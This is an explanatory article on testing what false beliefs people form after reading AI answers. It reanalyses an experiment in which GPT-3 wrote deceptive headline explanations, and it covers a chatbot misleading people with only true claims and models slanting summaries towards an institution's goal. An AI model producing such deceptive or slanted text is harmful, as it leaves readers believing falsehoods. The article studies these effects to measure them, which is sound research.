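# Testing what people falsely believe after reading AI answers and explanations

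## What a belief test after AI text measures

A belief test is a set of questions that researchers ask people who have read an AI-generated text or talked with a chatbot, to find out what they now believe. Each question or statement in the test is a probe, and reading the text or having the conversation is the exposure. Advertising researchers and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, questioned consumers in much the same way long before today's chatbots, and the same reasoning applies to AI text.

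Someone asks a chatbot whether Brellin, an invented food supplement, helps with sleep, and gets this answer: "Brellin contains magnesium, which the nervous system needs. In a twelve-week trial, people who took Brellin fell asleep eleven minutes sooner at the end than at the start. Shops sell it without a prescription, and 200,000 people bought it last year." Suppose every sentence is true, but the trial also had a group who took dummy pills, and they too fell asleep eleven minutes sooner. Brellin worked no better than the dummy pills, yet a reader could easily come away thinking that it helps with sleep.

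### True sentences, false impressions

A fact-checker who goes through the Brellin answer sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. The FTC met the same difficulty with Lean Cuisine frozen meals, whose advertisements promised "always less than 1 gram of sodium". One gram is 1,000 milligrams, and sodium in food is usually measured in milligrams. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) reports that when the FTC's researchers asked shoppers to describe the message in their own words, between 43 and 60 per cent said the meals were low in sodium. The agency challenged that impression rather than the figure. In a case over Doan's back-pain pills, the FTC held that two claims were each literally true but together implied a superiority for which the maker had no evidence, according to the court opinion on FindLaw.

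*Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) concludes that researchers should examine what people believe, because a false claim does no harm if nobody believes it, and even a true claim can do a lot of harm if it produces a false belief.

Language models readily write slanted but accurate text when given a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a summary, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. With the goal, the summaries still contained between 98 and 99 per cent of the facts on each side, but favourable facts tended to come earlier. The wording also tilted towards the goal in all 12 configurations, as when a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". Counting the facts would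 have missed almost all of this. The scores describe only the summaries, so finding out whether the slant leaves readers believing something false requires testing readers.

Like a fact-checker, software that verifies facts one at a time can miss a false impression created by true statements. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built stories from true events in the wrong order. In one, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke violence that actually came first. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each, scored 50.45 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best judge of whole texts in the study scored 64.23. Those figures come from models that are now old, and newer ones may well judge whole stories better. But a method that checks each fact alone cannot detect when they are in the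 wrong order, whatever model it uses. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot restricted to true claims misled people this way.

### Trust, credibility and belief

Belief here means what a person thinks is true about the world, such as whether Brellin helps people fall asleep. Asking people how much they trust the chatbot doesn't measure this, because trust is a willingness to rely on a source. Credibility is also different from belief, since it is a judgement of how believable the source or its information seems.

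How much people say they trust an AI assistant can be a poor guide to whether they believe its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every one. On the fifth question, 61 per cent of them still adopted the assistant's answer. The same group later rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. They gave that rating after learning whether the fifth answer was right, so some of their distrust may have developed only then.

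Credibility ratings don't show whether a person believes a particular false claim, or whether the AI's answer caused the belief. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment at Penn State in which 477 people put a health question to a chatbot, received false information and rated how credible the chatbot was. A more conversational style raised the ratings, even when the misinformation was as crude as the claim that ginger can beat chemotherapy against cancer. But a participant might find the chatbot credible in general and still reject the ginger claim, or might have believed the claim for years. Satisfaction ratings reveal even less about false beliefs. The Brellin answer is short, clear and relevant, so a reader whom it had thoroughly misled would have no reason to rate it poorly.

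A record of who accepted the AI's answer doesn't show how much their confidence changed. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate claims on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after an AI response. Someone who moves from 60 to 90 on a factual claim still judges it true but is much surer of it. Wu and colleagues therefore count reversals of verdict separately from movements along the scale, and argue that accuracy and trust scores miss both of these subtle changes. A rating of how likely a proposition is, usually from 0 to 100, is called a credence, and most of what follows assumes that researchers record one.

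### Stated, implied and inferred

A belief test starts with choosing target propositions, the claims whose acceptance the probes should measure. The three kinds differ in how closely they follow the AI's wording.

A stated target is a claim the AI made outright. The experiment described next, on AI explanations of news headlines, uses stated targets. The stated claims in the Brellin answer are all true, so a probe about the eleven minutes would show only whether people had read the answer.

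An implied target is a claim that a reasonable reader would take from the text although no sentence states it. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) gives an example in which Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice replies that she saw him in the cafeteria, knowing that he has since left. For Brellin, the implied target is "Brellin helps people fall asleep sooner".

An inferred target is a belief that the reader infers from the text but that the text doesn't state. Someone who learns that shops sell Brellin without a prescription may conclude that it is safe to take with prescribed sleeping tablets. If that is also false, the belief could do more damage than the one about falling asleep, even though the chatbot never mentioned combining the two. The FTC once designed a test of this kind of inference, using advertisements for soup and cheese. Some people saw a health claim about fibre or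 calcium and others saw no health claim, to test whether the claim would lead people to think the food was lower in sodium or saturated fat.

The distinction between what a text implies and what a reader infers matters mostly for assigning blame. In *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception*, Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022) define misleading as when a proposition is false, a source represents it as true, and someone believes it because of that representation. They exclude a reader's mere misunderstandings from what the source represents, so the belief about sleeping tablets might not count against the chatbot. A test can still count it as a false belief caused by reading the chatbot's text.

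None of the three conditions mentions intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar definition of AI deception, based on the systematic production of false beliefs, that does not require the AI to have beliefs or goals of its own. A belief test gives evidence about how a text affects readers, and finding out why the model wrote it requires a separate inquiry.

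Another experiment by Paquin and colleagues shows that a test's result can depend on which claims it targets. They gave 396 adults with obesity one of three web pages for a fictitious weight-loss drug. The honest headline mentioned that the drug requires a reduced-calorie diet, the implicitly misleading one left the diet out, and the explicitly false one promised results with any diet. Participants then rated claims from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Leaving out the diet barely changed belief in the false claim that the drug is the only thing a person needs, which averaged 2.08, compared with 2.00 after the honest page. But it lowered belief in the true claim that a diet is necessary from 5.47 to 5.12. A researcher who tested only the false claims would have judged the misleading page harmless. A good test for Brellin would therefore also include the omitted fact as a target: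 "In the trial, people on dummy pills improved just as much."

### From first rating to debriefing

Once researchers have fixed the targets, they need a baseline for readers' beliefs. They can record credences before the exposure, randomly assign some people to a comparison group that answers the same probes without reading the AI's answer, or do both. Asking beforehand affects how people read the answer, because someone who has just rated whether Brellin helps with sleep will read with that question in mind, unlike most ordinary users.

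Participants then read the AI text, ideally in the form a user would see, and answer questions about it afterward. According to Andrews and Maronick, the FTC prefers open questions first and closed ones last. So a Brellin test might begin with "What did you learn about Brellin?" and only then ask for credences from 0 to 100. Asking the closed questions first would give people the researchers' phrases to repeat in their open answers.

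Some people say yes to almost anything, so the test needs a foil, a false proposition that the AI never suggested. The foil should be plausible for the product and unrelated to the message. In the Lean Cuisine case, the FTC accepted a question about sugar as a check on the answers about sodium. It was more critical of foils too close to a claim in the advertisement, such as cholesterol when the advertisement mentions fat, because many people link the two. "Brellin contains seaweed" would be a suitable foil, unlike "Brellin calms the nerves."

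Researchers must also ask participants whether a proposition is true, which is a different question from whether it was in the text. In the weight-loss experiment, 15 per cent of those who saw the honest page thought they had read that the drug was the only thing they needed, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw the page that left out the diet, although belief in that claim had barely changed.

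The test ends with a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what was false and why they were shown it. Jones and colleagues warned their students in the consent form that the study involved some deception. At the end, they explained that the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for set positions, and gave the students every question with its correct answer. In a Brellin test, researchers would tell all participants about the dummy pills, including participants in the comparison group, because they might otherwise take the probes as a hint that Brellin works.

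### The basic quantity

For a false proposition P, the effect of the exposure is a subtraction:

D = (mean credence in P among exposed readers) − (mean credence in P among comparable unexposed readers)

If people who read the Brellin answer give "Brellin helps people fall asleep sooner" a mean credence of 55, and people who did not read it give 40, then D is 15 points. We can't tell how much the answer changed belief from the 55 alone, because readers would have given the claim some credence without reading the answer.

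Russo and colleagues showed how misleading the single figure can be. They tested ten magazine advertisements and measured the share of people with a false belief rather than a mean credence. After seeing an advertisement that called granola bars "wholesome", 82 per cent of people greatly overestimated how nutritious the bars were, but so did 87 per cent of those who had not seen it. Of the people who saw an advertisement that understated the calories in bananas, 92 per cent believed a figure that was too low, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not seen it. The groups were small, between 15 and 46 people for each advertisement, but the banana result is hard to attribute to chance because half of the exposed group gave the exact wrong number from the advertisement and only one person in the other group did.

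If only the answer moves people's ratings, researchers can skip the comparison group and subtract each reader's first rating from the second. But this gives the wrong result when they select participants, or questions, by their first rating. Suppose everyone's settled credence in Brellin is 40, but ratings vary from day to day, so that on any day a third of people give 20, a third 40 and a third 60. Suppose also that reading the answer adds 15 points. Researchers who want to see whether the answer can persuade sceptics keep only the people who first said 20. These people's settled credence is also 40, so their mean rating would return to 40 the second time even if they read nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. After they read the answer, their mean is 55, so subtraction gives a rise of 35 points, although the answer added only 15.

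| Group | First mean rating | Second mean rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with the answer | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Everyone, without it | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| "Sceptics", with the answer | 20 | 55 | +35 |
| "Sceptics", without it | 20 | 40 | +20 |

The before-and-after change among the supposed sceptics is 35 points, more than twice the true effect. Subtracting the mean change among unexposed people the researchers selected in the same way gives the true effect of 15. The makers of Brellin profited from a similar error, since their eleven minutes were a before-and-after change, and people who took dummy pills changed by the same amount.

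This problem occurs in real experiments. Jones and colleagues chose a question on which each student had been least confident for the last conversation, and mean confidence on it rose from 21 to 76 per cent. Confidence would probably have risen somewhat if students had simply been asked again, but we can't tell how much because no group answered again without a conversation. The comparison between assistants is safer because the questions were selected in the same way for everyone. When the assistant had always been right, 95 per cent of students adopted its last answer, compared with 61 per cent when it had always been wrong.

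The meaning of D also depends on what the comparison group reads. Russo and colleagues found two of the ten advertisements misleading when they compared each with no advertisement, and six when they compared each with a corrected version. The granola bar advertisement was one of the additional four. Without the word "wholesome", 56 per cent of people held the false belief, compared with 82 per cent for the original. The original advertisement had exploited a misconception it had not created. The same could happen with Brellin. If the public already gives magnesium pills a credence of 55, the chatbot's answer might leave it at 55, giving a D of zero compared with no answer, while an answer with one more sentence, about the dummy pills, might have lowered it to 20.

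## Deceptive and honest explanations of news headlines

An AI that wrongly calls a news headline true can also explain why, and the explanation may persuade readers more than the verdict alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 589 people in the United States, who rated headlines before and after an AI told them whether each one was true. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs, explanations added to the effect, and deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. The last finding is the least certain, because people already leaned towards the truth, so honest feedback could change their ratings less. All three findings are based on only 28 headlines.

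### Twenty headlines, rated twice

Each participant saw 20 headlines in random order and rated each on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI's feedback and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either a bare verdict ("This is true" or "This is false") or a verdict with an explanation. In both groups, about half of the feedback was honest (the verdict was right) and the rest was deceptive (the verdict was wrong). Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. Nobody re-rated the headlines without seeing feedback, so the study compares deceptive feedback with honest feedback.

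One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US organisation that provides abortions and other reproductive care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have long surpassed, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it 12 sample explanations based on articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, then gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". The model would complete either sentence, so the same method produced honest and deceptive explanations. It wrote five of each for 40 headlines, 400 in all. Software ranked explanations higher if they were close in meaning to the headline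 and repeated few words. The researchers then checked the facts and logic of the highest-ranked ones, and discarded some at random to balance logically valid and invalid explanations. That left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists all 28 headlines. Seventeen are true and 11 are false. Nearly all 28 concern US politics or foreign affairs, and 11 mention Joe Biden.

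The two versions report different sample sizes, mainly because the earlier one also covers a parallel experiment on trivia. In the headline experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements, producing 11,780 pairs of ratings. In the trivia experiment, 610 people produced 12,200 pairs. The earlier version's results tables use the combined totals of 1,199 people and 23,980 observations. Its abstract gives 1,192 people and 23,840 observations, excluding seven people who failed an attention check. The 2025 paper covers only headlines, but its methods section still mentions 23,840 observations, apparently left over from the earlier version. The headline results are the same in both versions.

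### What verdicts and explanations did

The mean ratings after each kind of feedback follow from the regression coefficients that Danry and colleagues published:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a deceptive verdict than after an honest one. Adding explanations widened the difference by 0.32, to 1.03.

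A deceptive verdict lowered belief ratings of true headlines by 1.01, from 3.62 to 2.61, and explanations lowered them by a further 0.40. The paper reports these drops as 1.72 and 0.72, but those figures are interaction terms, which here measure how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. A deceptive verdict raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71, so its effect on true headlines was 0.71 minus 1.72, or −1.01. Explanations raised ratings of false headlines by a further 0.32, so their extra effect on true headlines was 0.32 minus 0.72, or −0.40.

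Deceptive verdicts narrowed the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines by 1.72 points. People rated true headlines 1.94 points above false ones after honest verdicts, but only 0.22 points above after deceptive verdicts. When the deceptive verdicts came with explanations, people rated false headlines 0.28 points above true ones.

These contrasts combine the harm of deceptive explanations with the benefit of honest ones. The last two rows of the table show what an explanation adds to a wrong verdict. With the explanation, ratings were 0.25 points higher for false headlines and 0.25 points lower for true ones. Each difference is about 6 per cent of the scale, so most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself.

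The effects might be larger with an assistant that people have learned to rely on. The AI in this study was wrong about half the time, and some of its mistakes must have looked suspicious even though participants never saw the correct answers. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students followed an assistant more readily when it had always been right.

Explanations made less difference to belief in trivia, such as the claim that the black box in a plane is black. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, more than for headlines, but explanations added only 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so need no reasons to change their minds. The contrast with headlines, where explanations added 0.32 points, could also be due to chance. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 0.15 for the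 trivia figure and 0.12 for the headline figure. The difference between the two figures is about 1.6 times its own standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

### Logic, reflection and trust

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict is right. In one deceptive explanation, the AI rejected the true headline that Biden had visited US troops in Poland, on the grounds that he had never visited them there. This explanation is false but valid, because if he had never visited them there, the headline would have to be false. In another, the AI supported the false headline that Anthony Fauci, a leading US government scientist, had won the Nobel Peace Prize, on the grounds that he was honoured for his research on HIV. This explanation is invalid, because he could have been honoured for that research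 without winning the prize.

For false headlines, the effect of deceptive feedback was 0.35 points smaller when the explanation was invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that some people noticed the faulty logic, and that teaching people to reason better could protect them.

The evidence for this is thin. Only four of the deceptive explanations for false headlines were valid and seven were invalid, and each belonged to a different headline. The invalid ones included explanations for claims that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce and that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have resisted those because the headlines were absurd, regardless of the explanation's logic. The results table also lists 11,780 ratings, although the people who saw explanations gave only about 6,000, so the analysis seems to include people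 who never saw them. A better test would give some readers a valid explanation and others an invalid one for the same headline.

People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first answer that comes easily to mind, were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback either, with or without explanations. But the test had only three questions, so it was a coarse measure and could have missed a modest protective effect.

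People who trusted the AI more were more affected by its deceptive verdicts. On false headlines, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with an extra 0.35 points of belief. Trust did not significantly change the additional effect of explanations. But the researchers asked about trust after the rating task, so people may have trusted the AI because it had persuaded them.

More surprisingly, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more swayed by deceptive explanations of false headlines, by 0.18 points per standard deviation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason. But the same uncertainty applies here, because participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, and reading an explanation may have made them feel better informed.

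### Room to move

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institution, describes deceptive reasoning as potentially more persuasive than accurate reasoning. This claim is based on how far ratings moved after an explanation, with deceptive explanations moving them 0.40 points further than honest ones on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, meaning they did not publicly commit to it before collecting the data. They also measured absolute change, which ignores direction. If someone reads a deceptive argument that a headline is true, disbelieves it and lowers their rating from 2 to 1, that counts as one point of persuasion.

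A larger problem is that people's initial ratings limit how far they can move in each direction. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can go down by only one point after honest feedback, but up by three after deceptive feedback. The deceptive explanation could therefore produce a larger average change without being more convincing.

We can estimate the first ratings from the published averages. After honest explanations, false headlines had a mean rating of 1.61, and the average change was 0.39. If nearly everyone who changed their rating moved towards the AI's verdict, the mean first rating was about 2.0. The same calculation for deceptive explanations gives 1.96 (2.64 minus 0.68). For true headlines, this method gives a mean first rating of about 3.25. The two estimates for each kind of headline agree closely, which suggests that few people moved against the verdict, though only the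 individual ratings could confirm this.

| Headline and explanation | First rating | Room to move | Average change | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, honest | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False, deceptive | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True, honest | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True, deceptive | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |

Deceptive explanations changed belief in false headlines more than honest explanations did, but the change was a smaller share of the maximum possible. For true headlines, deceptive explanations changed belief more both in absolute terms and as a share of the maximum.

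Dividing by the available room is a crude correction, but a model of a reader who weighs all evidence alike leads to the same conclusion. In the model, a rating of 1 means a credence of 0 per cent, a rating of 5 means 100 per cent, and the reader assumes that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. A reader who rates a false headline 2.0 therefore starts with a credence of 25 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, which gives the credence that new evidence warrants, this should fall to 12.5 per cent if the AI says "false" and rise to about 44 per cent if it says "true". On the rating scale, the fall is 0.50 and the rise is 0.75.

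This imaginary reader finds deceptive and honest feedback equally convincing, yet moves 0.25 points further after deceptive feedback, close to the 0.29 in the experiment. If the reader assumes the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.14. On true headlines, where people started near the middle of the scale, the same calculations give differences of 0.08 and 0.04, compared with 0.40 in the experiment. Starting points could therefore explain about half or more of the result on false headlines, but little of the result on true ones.

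Part of the remainder may come from GPT-3 writing better denials of headlines than confirmations. One true headline reported that Florida's House of Representatives had passed a bill creating an election police force. The deceptive explanation denied that the House had passed or considered such a bill. The honest one said only that the bill creates an office called Election Crimes and Security, which doesn't show that it passed. Of the 17 honest explanations for true headlines, nine were logically invalid, and one wrongly called Jens Stoltenberg, then the head of NATO, its deputy secretary-general. A newer model might argue equally well for both.

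The design of the slider could also have widened the gap. For the second rating, the slider started at participants' first answer, and they were asked whether they would like to revise it. Someone who had rated a headline 2 and then read that it was false might have become surer but seen no reason to move the slider, while someone who gave the same rating and read that it was true had an obvious reason to reconsider. A slider with no starting value would have made both give a new answer. The discussion of wrong and flattering answers below covers the difficulty of recording how sure people are.

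The experiment shows that deceptive explanations moved these ratings further than honest ones, but it is much weaker evidence that deception persuades better in general. In an experiment described below, chatbots had roughly equal effects when they argued for conspiracy theories and when they argued against them. A fairer test would use headlines that a separate group had already rated close to 3, where opinions can move equally far in both directions. It would also use honest and deceptive explanations that people judge equally well written.

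### Headlines are a sample too

The 589 participants serve mainly as a sample of people in general. The 28 headlines are likewise a sample of the many that an AI might explain, and a different 28 would have given somewhat different results. Stimulus sampling means testing several stimuli, here headlines with their feedback, so that the result does not depend on any one of them.

Researchers often ignore this second source of chance. They average each person's ratings over all the stimuli and then test only whether the result would hold for other people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny show in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that this can seriously bias the results. In a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they warn that the significant effects researchers then report may not recur with different stimuli.

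Their remedy is a model with crossed random effects. It estimates how much the effect varies from reader to reader and, separately, how much it varies from headline to headline. The effects are "crossed" because many readers rate the same headline and each reader rates many headlines. When every headline appears equally often with honest and with deceptive feedback, the standard error of the average effect, in a slightly simplified form of their notation, is:

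SE = √( V_readers / p + V_headlines / q + V_rest / n )

Here p is the number of readers, q the number of headlines and n the total number of ratings. V_readers and V_headlines are the variances of the effect across readers and across headlines. V_rest is the remaining variance of single ratings, multiplied by four because the ratings are split between two kinds of feedback.

Recruiting more readers increases p and n, so the first and last terms shrink towards zero. The middle term contains only the number of headlines, so it stays the same. With ten thousand readers, we could measure almost exactly how people respond to eight particular headlines and still not know how they would respond to a ninth.

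The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across headlines and 0.5 points across readers, that single ratings have a residual standard deviation of 1, and that each reader rates eight headlines.

| Readers | 8 headlines | 28 headlines | 112 headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
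| Unlimited | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The bottom row is the assumed standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of headlines, which gives about 0.18 for eight headlines (0.5/√8) and about 0.09 for 28 (0.5/√28). Spreading 112 headlines over 100 readers gives a smaller error than showing the same eight headlines to 10,000 readers, with a hundredth of the ratings.

A small set of headlines also limits statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. Judd and colleagues show that when the stimuli are few, power can level off far below 100 per cent however many people take part, although many researchers assume that enough participants will bring it close to 100 per cent. Under the assumptions above, with a true average effect of 0.3 points and unlimited readers, an experiment would detect the effect about 85 per cent of the time with 28 headlines, but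 only about 30 per cent of the time with eight. Studies often use few stimuli. In one meta-analysis of research on judging deception, studies had an average of 80 participants and only 12 targets for them to judge.

### How secure the headline results are

Danry and colleagues write in their methods section that they assumed independent errors, which would ignore that the same headlines and readers recur. However, the captions of their results tables describe standard errors clustered by participant and headline, which adjusts for this. The published standard error for the comparison of honest and deceptive explanations on false headlines supports the captions. It is 0.10, whereas treating the 2,336 ratings as independent would have given about 0.04.

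This comparison had only 11 headlines, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small with so few. The published standard error of 0.10 can be right only if the effect's standard deviation across headlines was at most 0.33. If that standard deviation were 0.5, as in the table above, the standard error would be at least 0.15, and the difference of 0.29 would be less than twice its standard error.

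Even with the published error, the significance of the result depends on how we allow for the small number of headlines. The paper gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference existed) of 0.003. Treating the 11 headlines as the units of analysis raises it to about 0.013, which weakens the finding but is still below the usual limit of 0.05. The result for true headlines is more secure because it has 17 headlines and a larger difference. Neither calculation corrects for the unequal room to move, which would distort the comparison with any number of headlines.

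A study can include more headlines without giving each participant more work, because different participants can rate different headlines. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each respond to 15 stimuli, for a total of 450 responses. The experiment covers 15 stimuli if everyone sees the same set, 45 if the participants are split into three groups with separate sets, and 450 if each person sees a unique set.

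A language model can easily write hundreds of explanations, but someone has to check them. The headline experiment began with 400 explanations and used 56. It used only one honest and one deceptive explanation per headline, so when the effect differed between two headlines, either the headlines or GPT-3's wording could have been responsible. GPT-3 had written five explanations of each kind for each headline, and showing readers several of them would have separated the two causes.

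Choosing only the best explanations makes the stimuli more alike, which reduces the error, but the results then apply only to explanations selected in a similar way. The selection makes sense here because the researchers wanted to see what deceptive explanations could do at their best. An ordinary user, however, reads whatever the chatbot writes. To find out how often such answers mislead people, researchers would have to use an unfiltered sample, including clumsy answers.

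Repeating the experiment with new participants and the same 28 headlines would leave open whether the result depends on those headlines. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends also drawing a new, comparable and often larger set of stimuli. A replication with AI explanations would then use new headlines, with fewer of them mentioning Biden, and several explanations of each headline from a current model.

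## Open answers about medical cases and true-or-false statements about politics

In the headline experiment, people could respond only by moving a slider under a headline the researchers had chosen. A slider is a closed probe, which offers only fixed answers, so it could not detect any other false belief that an explanation left behind. An open probe lets people answer in their own words, and researchers then code the answers, or sort them into categories. Two large British experiments comparing chatbots with ordinary ways of looking things up show what each format is good for. One asked people what illness a patient might have, and the other asked them to rate true and false statements about politics.

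### Naming the illness

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients, drawn from ten scenarios. In one scenario, described in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. An important clue is that it hurts to look down, while the details that he drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams are distractions. The researchers randomly assigned people to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly Google.

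Participants then answered an open question about which condition might explain the symptoms. They also answered a closed question by choosing a course of action, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Physicians had agreed unanimously on the relevant conditions and the right action for each scenario. The student had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needed to go to hospital immediately. An open answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition.

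| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | about the same as with a model |

VentureBeat writes that people without a chatbot were 76 per cent more likely to name a relevant condition. But 47.0 per cent is only 36 per cent more than 34.5 per cent, so the 76 per cent figure probably compares odds rather than probabilities.

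The three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) said that the company had phased out the version in the study, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. We can therefore learn little about today's chatbots from the percentages, but the open question has the same strengths and weaknesses with any model.

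### What a missing answer means

GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of its conversations, but at most 34.5 per cent of people's final answers included one. So in at least 31 per cent of conversations, or nearly half of those in which GPT-4o named a relevant condition, the person left it out of their final answer.

One of the researchers, a GP, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the diagnosis. Others may have considered it and rejected it, or thought it possible but written down only the most likely illness. The final answers look the same in all these cases. Asking a closed question afterwards, such as "How likely is it that the student has a bleed around the brain?", would help separate these cases, because someone who had rejected the diagnosis would give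 it a low rating.

The same problem affects false beliefs. If a reader of the Brellin answer doesn't mention sleeping tablets, we can't conclude that the reader thinks they are unsafe to take with Brellin.

Open answers can reveal mistakes that researchers didn't think to ask about. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave indigestion as the answer. Researchers who wrote their questions from the physicians' answer key would have asked about gallstones and might not have thought of indigestion.

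Open questions also suit conversations, because no two people have the same conversation. The Star describes two participants who had the same headache scenario but described it differently. GPT-4o told one that the headache might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. It told the other, who had written that the pain was sudden and the worst ever, to go to an emergency room. A list of the claims made in one conversation would be useless for the other.

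The published score makes little use of this advantage because it counts only right answers. Someone who wrote "indigestion" and someone who wrote "no idea" would both fail, although only the first holds a false belief about the case. According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and people adopted about 1.33 of them, only about a third of which were correct. To test for false beliefs, researchers could check the transcripts to see whether the chatbot had suggested each wrong condition people named, and then compare how often people named that condition with and without a chatbot's help.

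### Coding free answers

Coders have to interpret open answers before they can count them. For the student with the headache, "bleed on the brain" is close enough to the physicians' diagnosis, but "stroke" is vaguer, and "something serious, maybe meningitis" reflects a sensible worry but suggests a different illness. Coders therefore use a codebook that defines each category and gives examples that fall just inside and just outside it. The codebook also needs rules for hedged answers and for people who repeat what the chatbot told them without saying whether they believe it.

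These scoring rules can change the results. If one relevant condition is enough for a correct answer, people who list five illnesses have an advantage over people who name only one. Scoring only the first condition named would be stricter and could change how the groups rank.

Experts can interpret the same chatbot behavior differently. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the chatbots' communication skills in 12 of the 1,800 conversations from the Oxford study. They did not know which model was used or whether the participant later chose the right action. When one chatbot failed to respond, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other called it "hostile".

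For this reason two coders usually work through the same answers separately, without knowing which group each answer came from. The share of answers on which they agree can look reassuring when it shouldn't. Suppose each coder finds a certain false belief in 20 of 200 answers, but only ten of those are the same answers. They disagree on 20 answers and agree on 180, which is 90 per cent. Yet two coders who each picked 20 answers at random would agree on about 82 per cent, because most answers don't express the belief. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

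κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa this low is a reason to rewrite the codebook and code the answers again.

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of answers in minutes, but researchers still have to code a sample by hand to find out how often the model is wrong. They should check this separately for people who read the AI text and people who did not. Suppose the model correctly flags 80 per cent of the answers that express a false belief and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If these rates are the same in both groups, a true difference of 20 points between the groups will appear as 15.

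Error rates that differ between readers and non-readers are more dangerous. People who have just read a text tend to repeat its phrases, and a model might misclassify "it said Brellin helps you sleep" as a statement of belief. If the model wrongly flags 15 per cent of readers' answers and 5 per cent of non-readers' answers, the results will show a ten-point effect even if nobody believes the claim.

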